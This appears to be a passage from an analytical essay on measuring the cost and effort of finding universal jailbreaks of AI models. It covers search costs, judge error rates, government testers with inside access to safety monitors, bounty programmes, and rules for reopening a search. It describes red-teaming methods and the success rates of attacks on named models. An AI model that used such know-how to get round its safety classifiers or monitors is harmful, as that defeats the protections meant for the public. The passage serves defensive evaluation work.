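For the two models on which the search found no universal jailbreak, FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost an attacker at least about $14,200 on average. The estimate uses the rule of three, which limits universal jailbreaks to at most 0.3% of the random combinations. At that share, an attacker would need about 333 candidates on average, but would have a 10% chance of succeeding within the first 35, at a cost of about $1,500. The $14,200 minimum may also be too high for an efficient attacker. Timm and colleagues give the same figure whether or not the attacker first tries each candidate on a few requests, although this shortcut made Grok and Gemini about 5 to 11 times cheaper to break.

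The automated judge could have missed some successful jailbreaks. It missed 23.6% of the replies that people counted as successful attacks. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, just above the threshold. In biology the judge missed a third, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%, below the threshold. The misses probably cluster on borderline replies, since the same judge had confirmed ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it looks. People also checked 100 replies each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two models that were rarely jailbroken, and found no successful attack that the judge had missed.

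### Did the two models stay unbroken?

Testers had already broken GPT-5.6 before FAR.AI tested it. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the July launch, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that the institute found for GPT-5.5, which also has a clean record in FAR.AI's tests. A skilled person who adapts their attacks can therefore break a model within hours even if it has withstood 1,500 fixed combinations.

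Unlike ordinary attackers, the institute could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and could see at once how the classifiers had labelled each message. Anthropic says such access let the government testers it worked with target promising areas instead of searching blindly. An outsider would probably need longer, but nobody has measured how much longer.

There is less evidence of a serious break for Fable 5. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak, though it had written earlier that someone would probably find one eventually. Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek* on a claimed jailbreak that Anthropic disputed. The company found that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Franco's adaptive attacker found a real weakness, but not a universal jailbreak. Anthropic is the model's developer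 and made its statements before FAR.AI's test, so we can't tell from them whether someone has broken the model since.

### Hours, bounties and graphics cards

Time to first break is a useful measure because attackers also have limited time, but it needs to include the hours of testers who found no break. If breaks occur at a constant average rate, then after $T$ hours without one, we can be 95% confident that the average time to a break is at least $T/3$. *Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)* reports over 1,700 hours of red teaming against a new set of Anthropic filters. No attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. By this formula, the average time to such a break is at least about 570 hours for testers like these, provided that every hour of testing is equally likely to produce one.

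SC Media's account of the tests before Fable 5's release shows how a fixed time limit can mislead. The security company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to create ransomware with Opus 4.8 behind Fable's safeguards, and failed. Trajectory Labs spent five days on the same setup and exploited a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The tasks were different, so the extra time may not explain the result, but a team that gave every tester 20 hours would have missed any successful attack that took five days.

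Computing time can be a poor substitute for a different kind of search. OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs looking automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. With the safeguards on, the model using the best jailbreak initially solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and none after OpenAI added defences. But the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in hours. This suggests that skilled people with inside access might find more with the next $1 million. The automated search wasn't necessarily a waste, since it helped improve the defences and OpenAI doesn't give the order of events.

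A bounty programme pays mainly for success, so it costs little when nobody succeeds. It can also attract people with methods the team would never have thought of. Nasr and colleagues' competition offered $20,000, or about $690 per scenario, and participants broke all 29 scenarios. A private bounty before Fable 5's release drew 2,000 submissions but no jailbreaks.

| Target | Search | Effort | Result |
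|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Published jailbreak | 15 minutes | Worked on every request |
| Grok 4.5 | Random combinations | $58 on average | Universal jailbreak |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Random combinations | $278 on average | Universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 before launch | Government experts with inside access | Often hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks |
| Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Outside company | 5 days | One narrow success |
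| Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Outside company | 20 hours | Failed |
| Fable 5 | Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's newer filters | Red teaming | Over 1,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |

The rows use different definitions of success, so the table can't rank the models. The number of submissions is especially hard to interpret, because one submission may take ten minutes and another ten days. Organisers could fix this by asking every participant, including those who fail, to log their hours. An unclaimed prize also shows little if it was too small to interest the best attackers, or if they could sell a working jailbreak for more elsewhere. Anthropic has since opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, so that the search continues after release.

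### When to reopen a closed search

The most obvious reason to search again is a new version of the model. The expert had found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 had none in biology, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas. A model may also change without getting a new name. In August 2026, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol under the old name, while some products kept using the July version. Teams should therefore record the exact version they tested, along with its filters and settings.

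An update doesn't always require a full new campaign. Suppose the team in the first example stopped with a 1% chance that an attack existed, and there is a 20% chance that an update has made the old result irrelevant, which would put the probability back at 50%. The overall probability is then about 11%, and under the stopping rule the team needs up to 123 more runs, a little over half the original number. It should start with the attacks that worked on earlier versions.

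A new attack method can justify reopening a search even if the model hasn't changed. When the team gave up on its method after 103 failures, there was still a 34% chance that an attack existed. If a new method appears with the same prospects the old one had at the start, its first run is worth about $6,700 and costs $200. The case is weaker if the new method mostly finds what the old one would have found, which a known-solution test can check. A published break of a closely related model is also a good reason to look again, because it makes a similar weakness more likely.

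Cheaper computing also justifies more runs before stopping. If the price of a run falls from $200 to $100, the team in the first example should make 35 more runs, for $3,500. If it falls to $20, the team should make 114 more, for $2,280. Attackers benefit from the same price cut. If they spend as much as before, a tenfold fall in price lets them make ten times as many attempts, and the team then needs ten times as many attempts without a success to keep the attackers' expected successes below one.
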